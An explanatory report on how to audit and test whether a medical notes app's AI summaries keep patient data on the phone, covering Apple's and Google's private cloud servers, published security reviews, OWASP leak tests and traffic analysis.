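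Firebase (2025) describes a web app that lets users summarise notes, emails or articles "directly on their device" and automatically sends the request to the cloud if the device is offline. An offline device can't reach the cloud, so Firebase presumably means that the local model is unavailable. Either way, users of such an app might believe that their notes stay on the device.

A reviewer can look for signs of cloud use in the code, because Firebase's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps* requires developers to name a cloud model for every setting that can use one. If a feature is advertised as local but its code names a cloud model, the reviewer should ask why. Android Developers' *Hybrid inference* recommends App Check for cloud requests, which protects the publisher from unauthorised use and inflated bills. App Check doesn't protect the patient from disclosure,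 so its presence shouldn't reassure the reviewer.

On iPhones, the developer explicitly chooses whether an app uses the phone's own model or Apple's servers. In a video for developers, Apple (2026) switches an article-summarising app from the local model to the servers by changing one line of code. The servers accept 32,768 tokens at a time, compared with 4,096 for the local model on iOS 26 and 8,192 on newer devices with iOS 27, so a long patient history might fit only on the servers. The servers are also free for publishers with fewer than two million first-time App Store downloads (MacRumors, *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates*, 2026).

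Apple tells developers that the local model and the server model "both offer privacy", but the server model needs a connection and has a daily limit for each user. Using it for long notes would break an app's promise to work offline, whether or not the notes stay private.

A careful publisher would have the app ask the doctor before each transfer, show where the note will go, and leave it unsummarised if they decline.

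### Do private cloud servers extend the phone?

The servers in Apple's video belong to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple built to handle AI requests that are too demanding for the phone. Google has a similar system called Private AI Compute. Both companies present these servers as an extension of the phone's protection. If they are right, a note could go to a data centre without leaving the boundary.

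Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* starts from a concession. The server needs unencrypted access to the request, so Apple can't protect it the way it protects iMessage, where Apple never sees the text. Apple tries to make the server behave like a locked phone instead:

- The phone encrypts the request for particular servers, and only after checking that they run software listed in a public log.
- The server deletes the request once it has answered. It has no remote login for staff and no general-purpose logging, and it discards the encryption keys for its storage at every restart.
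- A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. Only a few servers can decrypt any one request, so an attacker who controls one server can't aim at a particular doctor.
- Researchers can download the server software and inspect it.

The security company Trail of Bits reviewed Apple's announcement when it appeared. Its review, *PCC* (2024), calls the design far better than many existing ones. It adds that Apple can keep its promise to retain no data when answering requests, but not if Apple ever used the data for training.

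Google's *Private AI Compute* states that sensitive data remains "accessible only to you and no one else, not even Google". According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the servers discard user data when the session ends and block outgoing data by default. It also says that outside companies run the relays. Pixel owners can check their phone's network log to see when the phone has used Private AI Compute.

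The two designs differ in who checks the servers. An iPhone itself compares a server's attested software with the public log. A Pixel checks that the server controls a certain key, which Google's internal systems release only to servers that have passed attestation. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

The argument against calling this an extension of the phone is that someone else's computer processes the note in readable form. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, the reviewers Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) explain that whoever designs the hardware can always add a hidden way out for the data. Computing on encrypted data would avoid this, but it is far too slow for AI models. The reviewers conclude that Google has strongly limited the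 risk to users unless Google "as a whole organization" decides to expose their data. The system therefore offers good protection against a rogue employee, but the claim that "not even Google" can access the data is too strong.

Some information escapes even when the system works as intended. Anderson and colleagues note that the system doesn't pad messages, so an eavesdropper can work out a note's length from the length of its encrypted form. Timing might link a request to a person, although other users' traffic makes this hard. A court could also try to make Google and the relay company combine their records.

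Private servers don't limit what the phone sends. Chung and Badhe point out that Private Cloud Compute's safeguards begin only after the phone has assembled the request, so they can't show that the request contained only necessary data. This matters most for assistants that draw on many apps. In *The future of Siri*, cryptographer Matthew Green calls the context Apple's assistant uses "the raw data of your life".

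The companies involved can also change even if the notes app doesn't. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA and Intel hardware. Apple keeps control of the software and says its devices will trust only software it has approved, but it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Scientific American commented that until Apple opened the new arrangement to inspection, users would largely have to take the company's word that it was secure. Google Cloud says Google and Apple have developed open-source software for the host machines so that others can inspect it. The change could have violated a hospital's data boundary that listed "Apple's data centres" as a permitted recipient, but not one that listed "servers running software that Apple has approved".

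Apple and Google are right that these servers are much safer than an ordinary cloud service, but the data has still left the phone, as their critics say. Sending a note to Private Cloud Compute makes the claims "your notes never leave the phone" and "the AI runs on your phone" false. "Only you can read your notes" may well remain true, provided the system works as described and Apple doesn't change it. Because the note is also on the phone, using even a very secure server adds another place where it could leak. The publisher could honestly write, "We send long notes to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which deletes them after answering."

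Hospitals have to decide for themselves what counts as data leaving the boundary. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations that need outside processing to use only approved environments that meet their privacy, security and jurisdictional requirements. Attestation helps with the security requirements, but a hospital can't use it to determine which country's courts have power over the server.

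### What outside reviewers examined

In the video for developers, Apple says that researchers have independently verified its privacy promises. The published reviews cover less than that.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the client software on a Mac and an iPhone. They confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol but found flaws in the tokens that authorise requests. They could use a "one-time" token between two and five times, and the servers accepted a longer-lived token after the researchers blanked out its signature. A value stored with each one-time token could also show which requests came from the same device token, though only the server that processes a request receives everything needed to make the link. None of this exposed the content of anyone's request. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified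 its documentation, but didn't change the checks.

Dittmar and colleagues' most relevant finding for the notes app is that macOS 15.4 proofread and rewrote text locally but used Private Cloud Compute to summarise it. The system routed requests without telling the user and offered no setting to use only local models. The paper's table lists Mail's automatic previews as local, and only summaries on request and suggested replies as remote. This contradicts the paper's statement that switching on Apple Intelligence sends all of a user's emails to the servers.

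They also found that the server's answers didn't depend on earlier requests. That fits Apple's promise to keep nothing, but a server could store requests without using them in later answers.

The accounting firm EY (2026) examined how Apple sets up and certifies the servers, and found the controls effective from May 2025 to April 2026. EY gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services and didn't examine users' devices. The examination also ended before Apple announced the move into Google's data centres. EY intends its report only for Apple, members of Apple's security research device programme and Apple's enterprise customers, so hospitals outside those groups can't rely on it.

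NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute took 100 person-days and produced 11 findings, three of medium risk and none higher. It excluded the phone apps that use the system and the AMD-based platform that isolates some of the servers. Two of its checks bear directly on data leaving the boundary:

- *Crashes.* Google made three server programs crash while the reviewers watched by screen share, and none of them saved a copy of its memory. Staff could still read the programs' error messages, which might contain user data. Google replied that it automatically removes such data from them.
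- *Outgoing connections.* The reviewers looked at more than 370 internal services that the servers could contact, and found few obvious privacy concerns. They call this a "light-touch review". The restrictions on these connections also guard only against accidents, because a malicious program could ignore them.

At the time, only Google and auditors to whom it gave internal access could check whether someone had compromised the system.

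### Auditing a whole feature

Reviewing one server or one phone component can't show whether a feature works as promised. Chung and Badhe, both of Google, propose a method for auditing the whole feature.

The auditor first draws a *feature boundary* around one task, such as summarising a note. The boundary includes everything the task depends on: data sources, model calls, stored results, outside tools, network routes, logs and updates. A route that belongs to another component is an *adjacent path*, which the auditor can assess separately but can't ignore. In the notes app, the crash-reporting library and the cloud backup are adjacent paths. The auditor may mark a path "not applicable" only with evidence that it doesn't exist. If nobody knows whether it exists, the auditor marks it "undetermined".

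The auditor then grades the evidence for each claim. E1 is a policy statement, such as a sentence on the store page. E2 is a published design or a configuration that the auditor can inspect. E3 is a record of the system running, or a completed outside evaluation with a defined scope. E4 is a full set of tests that includes attempts to make the control fail, repeated after updates.

Finally, the auditor gives each kind of control a level from 0 to 3.

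| Level | What it means | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control is absent | Proof of absence; a lack of information isn't enough |
| 1 | A general policy or broad setting exists | At least E1 |
| 2 | The control is specific to this feature | At least E2 |
| 3 | The system enforces the control, and tests confirm it | E4 for the same claim |

Chung and Badhe applied the method to Apple's Foundation Models framework, Private Cloud Compute, AICore with Gemini Nano, and Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature that saves and indexes snapshots of the user's screen. They worked from public documents and ran no tests on devices.

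| Feature | Access to data | Limits on combining data | Retention | Tools and fallback | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Models (2025 version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| AICore with Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

The column on tools and fallback matters most for data leaving the boundary, and it is undetermined in every row because the companies' documents don't settle whether users get proper notice when a feature contacts a tool or a server. This doesn't mean that the four systems leak. Chung and Badhe would ask each company to specify what triggers a notice, who sees it and when, where the data goes and what kind of data it is. They would then want a record of a notice that the system actually delivered.

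The scores don't rank the products. Private Cloud Compute and Recall have identical scores, but they got their 2 for retention for different reasons: Private Cloud Compute is designed to keep nothing, while Recall documents what it keeps and for how long. A doctor would care far more about that difference than about the score.

The choice of systems is also somewhat suspect. Chung and Badhe assessed Apple's private cloud but not that of Google, their employer, although NCC Group's review of Google's was public. They acknowledge that this limits comparisons between companies. The scores they did give don't seem to favour Google. One author and a colleague scored the four systems separately and agreed on 19 of 20 items. They differed on AICore's accountability, which the author scored 1 and the colleague left undetermined. The published table uses the colleague's stricter answer.

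If the notes app used AICore, it wouldn't inherit AICore's level 2 for retention, and its own result for tools and fallback would stay undetermined until someone assessed the crash-reporting library. The store page's promise is E1 evidence, which supports level 1 at most. The publisher could offer E2 evidence by letting the auditor inspect the app's design and settings. E3 evidence would require someone to run the app, make it crash, force it to fall back and record what the phone sends.

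## Tests that detect data leaving the boundary

The boundary table for the notes app allows only two transfers off the phone: summaries to the hospital's record system and technical data to the publisher's server. To find out whether the app sends anything else, a tester has to run it with made-up notes and look for traces of them in network traffic, logs, shared files and backups.

The test numbers below come from the June 2026 index of OWASP's testing guide, where each has the prefix MASTG-TEST. The pass conditions are stricter than OWASP's, because a declared transfer still fails if the boundary table doesn't allow it.

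| Step | OWASP tests | The app passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List libraries and server addresses | Android: 0272, 0274, 0318. iOS: 0273, 0275 | The publisher can explain every library and address, and none gives note data to an unlisted recipient |
| 2. Trace data flows in the code | Android: 0202, 0231, 0318. iOS: 0297, 0303 | No path leads from a note, prompt, summary or embedding to a place outside the table |
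| 3. Plant marker data | None | The tester's equipment finds every marker in a trial upload |
| 4. Run the feature offline, then reconnect | None | The app writes a summary without a connection and makes no unlisted transfer afterwards |
| 5. Run the feature online and capture traffic | Android: 0206, 0319. iOS: 0281 | Note data goes only to the hospital's record system, and only as a summary |
| 6. Inspect logs | Android: 0203, 0231. iOS: 0296, 0297 | No marker appears in a log, even after errors and crashes |
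| 7. Inspect shared storage and backups | Android: 0200 to 0202, 0216, 0262. iOS: 0215, 0298, 0303 | No marker appears in either |
| 8. Repeat after an update | All of the above | Every earlier pass still holds, and the publisher can explain each new library and address |

OWASP wrote tests 0272 to 0275 to find libraries with known security flaws, but the tests begin with the list of libraries that the tester needs here.

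An unlisted transfer is still a problem when it is encrypted. The main concern in OWASP's *MASWE-0108*, a weakness entry identified by its draft number, is whether the app should send the data at all, even over a secure connection.

Chung and Badhe recommend testing with a clean account, invented data and an observation period fixed in advance. They also assess separately whether the feature works, because an app that never produced a summary would leak nothing and get a perfect result if leakage were the only measure.

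### Planting marker data

A marker has to be rare and survive the app's processing. "Patient A" would match many unrelated messages, and a summariser might replace an invented surname with "the patient". An invented drug with an odd dose, such as "quillamoxin 37 mg", works better because a good summary should keep it.

The tester should also plant a detail that a good summary would leave out, such as an unusual name for the patient's dog. If the drug turns up on an unexpected server, it could have leaked from either the note or the summary, but finding the dog's name there means the app probably sent the note itself.

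Chung and Badhe describe a similar test for a meeting assistant. The tester puts "cedar-04" in material the assistant may read and "orchid-17" in personal mail it may not. Any use of the forbidden mail, including a paraphrase, counts as a failure. The tester also removes the forbidden fact and reruns the task to see whether the output changes. For the notes app, a marker in the doctor's calendar could similarly reveal over-collection, even if nothing left the phone.

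Apps often convert text before sending it, for example by compressing it or encoding it in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The tester's software has to undo these conversions before it searches for the markers. To check that it does, the tester first has a small test program send every marker in each form. If the equipment misses any of these trial uploads, finding nothing in the real test would be weak evidence that the app sent no markers.

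OWASP demonstrates the method with a small Android app that logs planted values such as "MAS-Sensitive-Password". A script records the app's calls to the logging functions, and the planted values appear in the script's output.

### Following data through the code

Static analysis examines an app's code without running it, and dynamic analysis observes the app as it runs. *LLMs on support of privacy and security of mobile apps* (Nguyen, Carminati and Ferrari, 2025) describes how testers combine them, using static analysis to find suspicious code and then dynamic analysis to check what that code does.

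In static data-flow analysis, the tester names the *sources*, where sensitive data enters the app, and the *sinks*, where it could leave. In the notes app, the text field is a source, and network calls, log calls and shared files are sinks. The analysis software follows each value from the sources through the code. It might find that the app builds a prompt from the text field, keeps the prompt in a variable for its error handler, and passes that variable to the crash-reporting library. The tester would find this leak without crashing the app.

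FlowDroid, which Steven Arzt and colleagues published in 2014, is a well-known tool of this kind. Android apps have no single starting point, because the system calls different parts of an app when the user opens a screen, taps a button or answers the phone. FlowDroid models these calls. On DroidBench, a set of small test apps that the researchers wrote themselves, it found 93% of the leaks, and 86% of its warnings were correct. These rates may not hold for real apps, which are much larger.

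TaintDroid, which William Enck and colleagues published in 2010, was a modified version of Android that tracked sensitive data, such as the phone's location, by tagging it at run time. When an app copied the data or combined it with something else, the tag went with it, and TaintDroid raised a warning if tagged data reached the network. Unlike a marker, a tag can stay attached when the app compresses or encrypts the text. The researchers tested 30 popular apps and found 68 cases of possible misuse of private information across 20 of them. The tracking slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14%.

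Both tools are designed mainly for Java code, but AI runtimes such as llama.cpp are native code. A tool that can't follow the note through the runtime may treat the summary as new and harmless text. The tester can add a rule that model output and embeddings are as sensitive as the input they came from.

Tracking can also fail when the app makes a decision based on the note. Suppose the app contacts one server for pregnant patients and another for everyone else. The choice of server reveals the pregnancy, but a tool that follows only copied data raises no warning because the app copied nothing from the note.

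### Capturing what the app sends and stores

To read network traffic, a tester usually sends it through a proxy, a computer between the phone and the internet. The proxy presents its own certificate in place of each server's, and the tester sets the phone to trust it. The proxy can then decrypt each request, search it for markers and pass it on.

The tester should capture all of the phone's traffic, because the notes app may use an operating system service that makes its own connections. A recording limited to the notes app would miss those connections. A recording made beforehand, while the phone is idle, helps the tester recognise ordinary background traffic.

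The offline run doesn't prove that data stays on the phone. If the app summarises a note in flight mode, a model on the phone wrote the summary, but the app may have queued the note to upload when the connection returns. The tester therefore has to keep recording network traffic after reconnecting and search the app's private storage for files waiting to be uploaded.

In OWASP's *MASTG-TEST-0231*, the tester lists every place where the code writes to the log, and the app fails if any of them logs sensitive information. OWASP's *MASTG-TEST-0203*, which covers logging at run time, explains that since Android 4.1 only privileged system apps can read the shared log, but that some apps preinstalled on phones have this privilege. A note written to the log has therefore left the boundary. Android Developers' *Log Info Disclosure* warns that a generic error log may print sensitive data only for certain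 errors. The tester should therefore trigger some errors, for instance by cancelling a summary halfway or giving the app a damaged model file.

*Shared storage.* In OWASP's *MASTG-TEST-0201*, the tester uses Frida to record the files an app writes to external storage. The app fails if those files are unencrypted and leak sensitive data. OWASP notes that this recording misses some writes, including those made through Android's MediaStore, so the tester should also compare the shared folders before and after the run. For the notes app, even an encrypted note in a shared folder should count as a failure, since the boundary table allows notes only in private storage.

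Android's Auto Backup is on by default, so a developer who never thinks about backups may be sending notes to the cloud. OWASP's *MASTG-TEST-0216* checks whether the developer has explicitly excluded sensitive files. Android Developers recommends the standard backup system because other apps can't read its files and it supports encryption. That is good security advice, but the notes app's table doesn't list a backup company as a recipient. The tester should make a backup, restore it on a second phone and look for the notes there.

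The table also limits how long each kind of data may stay, so the tester should delete a note and search again later. Chung and Badhe would check every place that could hold a copy, including search indexes, embeddings, summaries, logs, caches and reports from a cloud fallback. AEPD, Spain's data protection agency, also wants evaluations of data flows to cover the data's whole life cycle.

These results apply only to the version the tester examined. In *Bug Fixes, Improvements, ... and Privacy Leaks*, Ren, Lindorfer and colleagues ran 7,665 releases of 512 popular Android apps, covering eight years, and found that apps tended to collect more personal information from one version to the next. After an update, the tester can start by comparing the old and new lists of libraries and server addresses, but should then run the other tests. A new model, a new operating system version or a setting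 that the publisher changes remotely can also alter where data goes, even if the app's version number stays the same.

### What phones and app stores report

Anyone can look up some privacy information about an app on their phone or in the app store. Part of it comes from observing the app, but much of it only repeats what the developer wrote.

| Source | Kind of evidence | What it can tell a tester about the notes app |
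|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Privacy Report | Observation by the phone | Which domains the app contacted, and which sensors and personal data it used, in the past week |
| Apple's record of Private Cloud Compute requests | Observation by the phone | Where the phone sent requests, after it sent them |
| Privacy manifest on iPhones | Developer's declaration | Which data the developer says the app collects, and which domains it uses for tracking |
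| Apple's privacy labels and Google's Data safety section | Developer's declaration | What the developer tells users about data collection |
| Android's Private Compute Core | System design | How certain system features reach the network, but nothing about the app's own traffic |

The App Privacy Report is useful because the developer doesn't write it. It would show that the notes app had contacted a crash-reporting company, but not whether the app had sent a patient's note or only a version number. *New research across 200 iOS apps*, by the marketing firm URLgenius, used this feature in iOS 15.2 to record the apps' network connections. It found that apps contacted other companies' domains more often than their own, and that it wasn't clear what data they shared. The App Privacy Report also can't show where data goes after it reaches the first server, which could pass a note on to anyone.

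Chung and Badhe similarly argue that the record of Private Cloud Compute requests can show the route a request took, but that a record the user exports later doesn't prove the phone gave notice beforehand.

A privacy manifest is a file that the developer includes in the app. OWASP's sample lists the types of data an app collects, whether it uses them for tracking, and its tracking domains. Branch, a marketing software company, explains that Apple requires manifests from libraries it considers particularly important for privacy. iPhones do act on one part of the manifest. Since iOS 17, they have blocked connections to declared tracking domains unless the user allows tracking, but connections to a tracking domain that the developer leaves out still work.

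A manifest can also be badly wrong. According to Atomic Computer's *How to Check Any iOS App's Privacy Manifest*, the official White House app declared no data collection, yet contained ten analytics frameworks from one supplier and contacted more than 30 outside hosts. The number of hosts doesn't establish what data each received, but it is hard to reconcile with the app's declaration.

Google requires nearly every developer on its store to fill in the Data safety form, even those who collect no data. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) compared the declarations of 20 apps with the data collection that the researchers found by static analysis. The researchers give Signal as an example of under-reporting and Instagram as an example of over-reporting. Twenty apps are too few to estimate how common such errors are, and a static finding doesn't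 by itself prove that data left the phone. *Lalaine* (2022) warns that false Apple privacy labels can mislead privacy-conscious people into downloading apps that collect a lot of data. OWASP tells developers to keep their declarations consistent with what the app does, but testers can't assume that they have.

The system features inside Private Compute Core have no direct internet access and must connect through a separate service whose source code Google publishes. A reviewer can read that code to learn which connections are possible. The notes app runs outside Private Compute Core, so these restrictions don't apply to it.

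### How leaks escape a clean test

A text search can miss note data that the app uploads in another form. Suppose the app converts each note into an embedding of 768 numbers, stores each number in two bytes and uploads the result. The upload is 768 × 2 = 1,536 bytes, or 2,048 characters in Base64. It contains no searchable text, so a search for "quillamoxin" finds nothing.

With the publisher's help, the tester can calculate the embedding of the test note and search the traffic for those bytes. Otherwise, the tester can look for a block of data that has the same length after every note, stays the same when the tester repeats a note, and changes when one drug name changes. Such a block depends on the note, and the publisher should have to explain it.

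*Delayed uploads.* A ten-minute recording won't include an upload that the app has scheduled for the night. Android and iOS both let apps postpone work until the phone is charging or has a suitable connection, so the tester should keep recording for several nights with the phone charging and on Wi-Fi. Static analysis can also reveal scheduled jobs, which the tester can then trigger by hand.

If the app falls back to sending a note to a cloud model in 1% of sessions, a tester who runs 20 sessions has only an 18% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance requires 299 independent sessions by the formula used earlier for probes, because the chance of missing the fallback in all of them, 0.99²⁹⁹, is just under 0.05.

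As with probes, repeating the same test adds little. Summarising one short note 299 times on a new phone may never trigger a fallback that depends on long notes or old phones. Deliberately creating conditions that could trigger a fallback is usually more efficient. Testers can delete the local model, fill the phone's memory or paste in a very long patient history. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that language models could operate an app's screens during tests, which might make hundreds of varied sessions practical.

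Even after 299 clean sessions, the fallback rate could be just under 1%. At that rate, almost 20 notes could go to the cloud each day at a hospital whose doctors write 2,000 summaries daily.

Chung and Badhe are similarly cautious about their meeting example, an imagined test in which the assistant had 48 opportunities to use forbidden material and never did. They would still call the result inconclusive unless the tester had fixed the coverage in advance and repeated the test after changes. Their caution is reasonable because an assistant that used forbidden material on 6% of occasions would still have about a 5% chance of never using it in 48 independent opportunities.

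The publisher's server is allowed to receive error counts. If a developer adds the text of each error message, and one message quotes the prompt, the app will send part of a note to that permitted server. The tester has to read the request to notice the leak, because the destination is the expected one.

### When an app's defences block the tester

An app with certificate pinning accepts only particular certificates or keys from its server. This protects patients from an attacker who has made the phone trust a false certificate. But a tester's proxy works the same way, so the pinned app will not connect through it. Since Android 7.0, apps have also by default ignored certificates that the user adds, which is a further obstacle to testing.

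OWASP's tests encourage both defences. Tests 0242 and 0244 on Android and 0385 on iOS check for missing pinning, and test 0286 checks for Android apps that trust user-added certificates, so an app that lets the tester's proxy read all its traffic could fail its security assessment. OWASP recommends pinning especially for L2 apps such as this one, but only for servers the developer controls. On an iPhone, the tester may therefore be able to read the app's traffic to an outside crash-reporting company even when they can't read its traffic to its own publisher.

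Attestation and tool detection can change what the app does during the test. The publisher's server may refuse a rooted phone, or the app may switch off summaries when it detects Frida. A dishonest developer could have the app upload notes only when it finds no testing tools. Nguyen and colleagues mention a related trick, in which an app asks for the user's consent and then ignores the answer.

A refused connection doesn't count as a pass, because the tester doesn't know what the app would have sent. The publisher still needs to explain any attempt to reach an unlisted server. If the server is listed, the result is undetermined until the tester finds another way to read the data.

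| Remedy | What the tester gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test build without pinning or tool detection | Readable traffic through a proxy | The released app may behave differently |
| Capture on a rooted phone, inside the released app | The data just before the app encrypts it | The app or server may refuse the phone; a library may use its own encryption code |
| Capture outside an unmodified phone | The released app's normal behaviour | Only destinations, sizes and times are visible |
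| Source review | Rare branches, scheduled jobs and conditions for fallback | Closed libraries and settings from a server are missing; the release may come from different code |

A test build is the most convenient option if the publisher cooperates. The publisher can leave pinning on, which can be less intrusive than removing it, and have the build save each connection's encryption keys so that the tester can decrypt the recording afterwards. As in the attestation tests, the server also has to accept the test build's signing certificate.

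To check that the test build behaves like the released app, the tester can run the two side by side with the same notes, with the released app on an unmodified phone, and record the traffic of each from outside. Both should contact the same servers at similar times and send similar amounts of data. If the released app contacts a server that the test build never does, the tester can look for the reason in the source code. This comparison could miss a small difference in content, but it would make it harder to pass off a cleaned-up test build as the released app.

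For an app that handles patient records, a hospital should ask for the test build, the outside recording and a source review together. If the publisher refuses to help, capture on a rooted device is the better choice, although it may reveal only a list of servers if the app is well defended.

### What encrypted traffic can suggest

A tester who can't decrypt a connection can still see how much data it carries and when. The tester can have the app summarise a 200-word note and then a 2,000-word one, which take up roughly 1,200 and 12,000 bytes in plain text. If the phone consistently sends about 10,000 bytes more after the longer note, the app is probably sending the note. Compression would shrink the difference without removing it. An upload that stays near 1,536 bytes whatever the note's length could be an embedding or an ordinary usage report.

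A cloud model that writes its answer word by word tends to produce a stream of small incoming packets. If that stream begins when the doctor taps "summarise" and stops when the summary is complete, the summary may well have come from a server.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured how much the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets reveal. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten language models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions, and recorded only those three features. A classifier trained on these recordings identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. With 20 models, the accuracy was still 92%.

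Recognising the kind of request was harder. The prompts fell into six categories, including summarising, writing code and solving mathematical problems. The researchers report a headline accuracy of 76.7%. Accuracy was 67.4% when the classifier used only the responses and was tested on prompts it hadn't seen in training, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In that test, summaries were the easiest category to recognise. The classifier identified 79.9% of them, and 75.7% of the interactions it labelled as summaries were summaries. Requests for summaries were also larger, with a median of 1,388 bytes against 283 or less for every other category, presumably because they include the text to summarise.

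The researchers measured these rates under favourable conditions. They ran the models on their own server, knew where each interaction began and ended, and gave the classifier only traffic from the models and categories in the study. A phone also sends traffic for email, maps and updates. Based on the figures for summaries, the classifier wrongly applied that label to about 5% of the other interactions. If the same error rates held on a phone where 100 out of 10,000 connections carried a summary request, the classifier would find about 80 of them and wrongly flag about 500 others. Only around 14% of its warnings would be correct. A hospital shouldn't accuse a publisher on that basis, but could use the warnings to decide which connections to examine in a test build.
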